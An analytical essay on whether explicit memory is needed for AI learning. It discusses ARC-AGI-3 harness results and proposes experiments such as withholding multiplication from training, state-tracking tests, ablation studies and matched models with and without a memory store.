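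With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests. It also used compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary.

Astra had a memory in both conditions, so the gap does not measure the effect of having one. In the standard harness, it kept detailed notes on the positions of objects, the rules of the game and unfinished plans, in a shorthand it had invented. In an example from ARC Prize, one short line records the turn number, the player's location, whether the player is carrying anything and which way they are facing.

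The adapter also changed two things at once. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same two changes in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI did not publish a score for either change alone. It also set its limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, though it considers the two limits similar for these games.

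Training may explain part of the gap. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and then continue with that reasoning still available, so they have had less training for a harness that deletes it. A model trained from the start to rely on visible notes might lose much less performance in the standard harness.

Retaining its reasoning also saves Astra work, because it doesn't have to analyse the whole game again before each move. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. So Astra did not score higher simply because it computed more. The adapter let it build on earlier computation as well as remember facts about the game, and the scores do not show how much each contributed.

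Park could fairly say that these results show how much worse a model performs when it loses the record of its past. They give less support to his claim about explicit memory, because retained reasoning and summaries are material in the context, which he compares to working memory. If such material does not count as explicit memory, Astra solved nearly all of the games without explicit memory. At maximum effort with the adapter, it also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Park expects explicit memory to provide this ability to learn so much from so little experience.

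He could answer that he already expects reinforcement learning to excel at tasks like these games. ARC Prize itself says the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world. They are also far shorter than a year-long project.

### When an agent does not use its memory

Feng and colleagues tested two agent systems with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Their own system, Continual Harness, scored 20.5 per cent, while the other, Hermes, scored 8.3 per cent. Both let the model save memories and skills, which are small programs it can rerun. Continual Harness also has a separate reviewer that rereads the record of play and improves what the agent has saved.

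The memory system, Continual Harness, scored higher than Hermes mainly because it used fewer actions. On the levels they completed, Continual Harness used about 1.5 times as many actions as people, and Hermes used about 15 times as many. Hermes completed more levels, 70 compared with 64.

Saved skills produced 62 per cent of Continual Harness's actions. In people, practised skills belong to implicit memory, so the stored knowledge that helped most may not have been explicit, although the model wrote its skills deliberately and could inspect them. Feng and colleagues did not remove the memories, the skills or the reviewer one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

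Hermes could save skills and memories but rarely did. Of its 18,717 tool calls, 86 per cent ran code and only about 13 saved a skill or a memory. It kept writing similar programs from scratch, including ones to read the board and search for routes. Lampinen and colleagues had found much the same in small networks, which gained little from retrieved documents until they had practised using them in training.

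## Experiments that would decide between the two accounts

The necessity claim is hard to refute because, as Park recognises, a model's failures count in favour of it, but the model's later successes may show only that its training data has grown.

Defenders of the sufficiency view can also avoid conceding by blaming any failure on too small a network or too little data, since there is always a larger network to try. An experiment can decide between the two accounts only if both sides agree beforehand on which results would change their minds.

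### Terms to agree before the test

Both sides would have to say before the test what "alone" excludes. If Park allowed written steps at first and ruled them out after a model had succeeded, the result would not decide between the two accounts.

They would also have to agree on what a pass means. Park says that a pass on his test would be "strong evidence of explicit memory", so if an ordinary transformer passed, he could say that it had explicit memory. That might be a fair description, but the necessity claim would still be false, because gradient descent would have produced something that, according to the claim, it cannot produce.

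Defenders of the sufficiency view would have to name a result they would accept as a failure. One possible test is to train networks of several sizes. If scores stayed near zero while the networks grew a hundredfold, the claim that a still larger network would succeed would become much less credible. A steady rise in scores would make that claim more credible.

The pass mark should be based on how people score on the same test under the same conditions. Otherwise critics can require a perfect score that no person reaches, and enthusiasts can accept a score that a ten-year-old would beat.

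### Withholding multiplication

Park considers leaving a skill out of training the most reliable test. In his example, a model that has never seen multiplication problems learns addition and the definition of multiplication, then has to do compound multiplication, such as 34 × 27.

The experimenters would have to train a new model from random weights on filtered text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that asking a current model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later, especially when that later knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

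The experimenters would have to remove more than the equations with a multiplication sign, because multiplication also appears in other forms in ordinary text, such as "four tickets at six pounds came to twenty-four pounds", and in recipes, floor plans and computer code. They would also have to remove division, since 24 ÷ 6 = 4 implies 6 × 4 = 24. Filtering this much text might damage the model in other ways, so they should also train an otherwise identical model on an equal amount of unfiltered text.

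Later stages of training can reintroduce knowledge that was left out of the original training text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a model on text from before 1931, then using a present-day model, Claude, to judge its answers during reinforcement learning. They concede that this made its behaviour more modern. After this training, an earlier version wrote in the list format of web articles. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) guarded against such influence by accepting only training answers made from the words of a source passage written before their cutoff, plus a few function words such as "the". A judge model that can multiply could similarly leak multiplication into a model trained without it, by rewarding answers that happen to use it.

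### Checking for leaks

Researchers usually check a filter by measuring the model's loss on a text, which is how poorly the model predicts it. Luo and colleagues did this with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Models trained on old text had higher loss on events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's loss stayed comparatively flat.

Measuring a model's surprise can mislead as a check on what it has learned. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff in 1840, compared several models' surprise at later events with that of a modern model. Relative surprise also rose in models of older text whose data did not stop in 1840, including one trained on a collection that contained the test text itself. Similarly, a model might show high surprise at "7 × 8 = 56" only because the sign "×" was missing from its training data, and still answer correctly that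 seven rows of eight chairs seat 56 people.

A better check would compare the probabilities a model assigns to true and false statements written in ordinary words. Over thousands of such pairs, a model that has learned no multiplication should assign about the same probability, on average, to true statements like "seven rows of eight make fifty-six" as to false ones like "seven rows of eight make fifty-four".

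An invented operation would be a further safeguard. Suppose a ◆ b means "start with b, then add a to it b times", so that 6 ◆ 4 is 4 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6, or 28. This takes almost the same work as 6 × 4, but no table of answers exists for it. If the model does equally well on both operations, leaked multiplication facts can't explain its success. The invented operation also allows a fair comparison with adults, who already know how to multiply.

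### Four versions of the test

Before the test, the model must be able to add reliably and must have learned, from unrelated examples, to follow definitions. It then receives a definition, such as "to multiply a by b, add together b copies of a", but no worked examples. The experimenters vary where the definition appears and whether the model may write out its steps.

Park describes the test in one sentence and does not separate these versions, so the predictions below follow from each side's general claims.

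| Where the definition is | Written steps | Necessity claim predicts | Sufficiency view predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the context | Yes | Failure | Success, apart from slips in addition |
| In the context | No | Failure | Success with small numbers at most |
| Learned into the weights | Yes | Failure | Failure after ordinary training, but success if training has rewarded the use of other learned definitions |
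| In an external store of text | Yes | Failure, because a text store is not explicit memory | About the same as with the definition in the context, apart from failed searches |

The accounts differ most clearly when the definition is in the context and the model is allowed to write out its steps, but Park could then say that the model was only working an abacus. He would have to decide before the experiment whether to include this version. If he excluded it, he would need to explain why a child who multiplies on paper from the same definition has done something different.

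Success without written steps would be the hardest result for him to explain. Failure would do little to decide between the accounts, because both predict it for large numbers. The multiplication networks described earlier needed special training before they could keep intermediate results within a pass.

The version with the definition in the weights tests whether a model can flexibly use what it has learned. Latent learning experiments suggest that the model will fail if its training never required it to use such definitions. But Lampinen and colleagues mention a study by Cook and colleagues in which models learned the code of functions during training and could later carry out those functions. Lampinen and colleagues also note that success rates in such studies are usually low. The informative comparison is therefore between a model that has only read definitions and one that has practised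 using hundreds of other definitions.

The pass mark should depend on how accurately the model adds. By the definition above, 34 × 27 takes 26 additions, so a model that gets each addition right 99 per cent of the time will reach 918 in only about 77 per cent of attempts, even if it follows the rule exactly. An answer of 884 means that the model added one copy of 34 too few, 952 means that it added one too many, and 61 means that it added 34 and 27. A model that used the fact that ten copies of 34 make 340 to do fewer additions would have gone beyond the definition.

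### The nearest attempts

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) used a similar design but withheld zero instead of multiplication. They took a large collection of web text, turned most numerals into words and discarded any document that still contained mathematical symbols, which left 45 per cent of the documents. They then trained a network the size of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on the remaining text. It assigned much lower probabilities to arithmetic than an otherwise identical network trained on unfiltered text.

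The network then practised 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zero appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. Over five runs the network mastered these sums but showed no sign of learning to solve problems such as 2 + 6 + 0 = 8. Networks without language training and two existing models with about a billion weights each showed no sign of learning this either.

A few examples made a large difference. When 64 of the 10,000 training sums contained zero, accuracy on new problems with zero passed 60 per cent, and with 1,024 it passed 90 per cent. Earlier training on language roughly halved the number of examples needed. The network went through its training set about 160 times, so it trained on the 64 sums with zero about 10,000 times. Learning was therefore slower than the small number of examples suggests, which fits Park's description of gradual learning quite well.

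The initial failure is weaker evidence for him, because nobody told the network what zero means. Park's test supplies a definition of zero as a number, which people took more than two thousand years to reach from a Babylonian placeholder. The network also had to answer without writing any steps. When Zeng and colleagues withheld each digit in turn, the network also struggled with nine and did best with digits in the middle of the range. They suggest that it could interpolate between neighbouring digits but could not extrapolate beyond them.

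Levine and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with up to 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens of text. All of the text predates the digital computer, so they could test whether models that had never seen a programming language could learn one from examples in the context. They showed the models some Python functions and asked for new ones. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked.

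All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, which is close to Park's question about whether a network that has learned only addition could subtract. But a model with a 1 per cent chance of making the right change on each attempt would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The result would be stronger evidence of that understanding if the model wrote the decoder correctly on most attempts.

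Models of the same design, trained on the modern web with the same amount of computation, did far better at the task. The models trained on older text improved slowly with scale, so this experiment does not show where the improvement would stop.

Dated text has other drawbacks. It contains plenty of multiplication, so it can test only later inventions. Later information also leaks into it. The model with 13 billion weights contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite a cutoff at the end of 1930. Models trained on dated text are also weak, so their failures may have nothing to do with memory. The 1913 model that Luo and colleagues built scored 43 per cent on a set of easy science questions, while a smaller modern model scored 77 per cent.

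A cutoff date can also make the test too hard. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would strongly support the sufficiency view, but failure would do little to decide between the accounts, because nearly everyone with a healthy hippocampus would fail too.

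Earlier studies of arithmetic used parts of the design. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) tested addition in base 19, which rarely appears in web text, and concluded that earlier language training helped in some way other than simple memorisation. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) found that networks learned from fewer examples when the examples included written steps, even without language training. Both studies trained the networks on the operation itself, which the omission test does not allow.

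### Following changes without notes

In Park's other test, a model must track a rapidly changing situation over a long stretch without writing the current state into its output. For example, an experimenter might describe 200 movements of people and parcels around a building and then ask where one parcel is. Park calls this an indirect signal.

One objection to the ban on notes is that people use paper too. Few could follow 200 movements in their heads, and nobody infers from their notes that they lack explicit memory. Park could reply that he forbids notes only to find out what the model can do without them, as a doctor testing a patient's memory might take away her diary. That is fair, but then the experimenters must also test people without paper and compare the model's score with theirs.

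People and transformers are hard to test under equal conditions. A transformer that isn't allowed to write can still reread every movement in its context, whereas someone who only hears the list has no record of it. The experimenters could give people a printed copy or prevent the model's attention from reaching more than a few sentences back. The difficulty is working out the current state if the list is available, and remembering that state if it isn't.

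Researchers would need a model whose output they can read in full, since many commercial models produce reasoning that users never see. A recurrent network would be a useful control because the formal limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass do not apply to it.

A more basic problem is that the test may not measure explicit memory even in people. People use working memory to keep track of a small, changing state, and amnesia usually spares working memory. If amnesic patients can follow five books as they change places on a shelf, passing the test does not require the kind of memory Park means. Researchers should test this on patients before drawing conclusions about models.

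Experimenters should vary the number of objects separately from the number of changes. A person who can keep track of five books for a long time but not 30 books for even a minute has run out of working memory. A model that can keep track of 30 books but fails after a certain number of swaps has a different problem, which an average over both kinds of difficulty would hide.

### Double dissociation

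Neuropsychologists use double dissociations to show that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. In a double dissociation, one kind of damage impairs the first ability but spares the second, and another kind does the opposite. A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because the damage may impair one task more only because that task is harder. Difficulty cannot explain both halves of a double dissociation. Park draws on findings of this type when he notes that hippocampal damage can spare language while disorders of the basal ganglia disrupt grammar.

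Researchers could look for the same pattern in a language model by separately disabling the attention heads that fetch information from the context and the feed-forward units that store facts from training. They would need one set of questions about invented facts in the context, such as the name of a fictional woman's dog, and another about facts from training, such as the capital of Peru. The undamaged model should do about equally well on both sets.

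Suppose a model correctly answers 90 per cent of questions that rely on its context and 90 per cent of those that rely on stored facts. Disabling its retrieval heads lowers the scores to 20 per cent on context questions and 85 per cent on fact questions, while disabling its fact-storing units instead reverses those scores. This hypothetical result would show that gradient training had built two separable memories, one fast and one slow. If every kind of damage lowered both scores together, Park's account of a single implicit system would look more plausible.

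The experimenters would have to use one batch of questions to choose which parts to disable and another to measure the effects. They would also have to disable an equal number of randomly chosen parts for comparison, since feed-forward layers do much more than store facts.

Experimenters could then test the damaged networks on planning, metacognition and symbolic reasoning. If disabling the fast memory destroyed an ability and disabling the slow one did not, that ability would depend on a memory that stores information after one exposure, as Park says it does in people. But gradient descent would have built that memory, as the sufficiency view claims. A network without its retrieval heads may fail simply because it cannot read the question, so the experimenters should use only questions that the damaged network can still repeat accurately.

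The ablations of the ABA-pattern circuit described earlier come close to part of this experiment, but they did not include the matching damage to stored facts. Even with a complete result, Park could still call the fast memory "working memory", because it lasts only as long as the context.

### Matched models with and without a store

To test the value of lasting memory, experimenters would have to train one model with a store that meets Park's eight requirements and another with no store, using the same data and the same total computation. The model with no store could use the computation saved for a larger network. A third model should have an ordinary text store, because otherwise an improvement would show only that some kind of lasting memory is useful, which few people dispute.

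| Function | Task | Necessity claim predicts | Sufficiency view predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term planning | Run a project over 60 sessions, with the context cleared after each and one condition changed halfway | Only the model with Park's store revises the right steps | The model with text notes does about as well |
| Metacognition | Answer, check or decline unfamiliar kinds of question | Park's store makes confidence much more accurate | Little difference, except in naming sources |
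| Symbolic reasoning | Apply a rule stated once to items never seen in that role | Only the model with Park's store keeps its accuracy | No difference, because the rule is in the context |

The symbolic task may be the most revealing. Everything the model needs fits on a page, so a store wouldn't supply any missing information. If Park's store still produced a large improvement, that would be hard to explain under the sufficiency view. The planning task is less decisive, because a model with neither notes nor a store must fail once its context is empty, however well it plans.

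An improvement might also come from the added components rather than from remembering new events. The Engram lookup table raised reasoning scores even though it could not store anything new during use. The experimenters should therefore repeat each test while preventing the memory store from accepting new entries. If the improvement remains, memory for new events did not cause it.

Lampinen and colleagues would instead expect a store to help when a task uses old information in a way that training never required, and to make little difference when the model has already practised that use in training. They also point out that in many retrieval studies the retrieved text may contain the answer word for word, in which case training the network on that text would work equally well. The tasks should therefore require the models to draw new conclusions from what they store. All the models with a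 store also need practice in using it.

The main practical obstacle is the lack of a store to test. Park himself thinks researchers are highly unlikely to meet all eight requirements at once, and suggests working on smaller problems separately. Experimenters could add one property at a time to an ordinary store, beginning with sparse codes or updates that do not depend on error. This would also show which requirements matter.

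Park could still explain a disappointing result. His store indexes representations that the language model supplies, and he says its success depends on whether the model's internal reasoning is explicit, which he considers an open question. In particular, the model must bind things that occur together into one joint representation instead of listing their features separately. A network that represented only "red", "blue", "cup" and "plate" could not tell a red cup on a blue plate from a blue cup on a red plate, and no store could recover the difference.

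Before adding a store, experimenters can test whether the network's activity distinguishes such pairs and whether its answers depend on that activity. If the network passes both tests and the store still does no better than plain notes, Park could no longer blame the result on missing joint representations.
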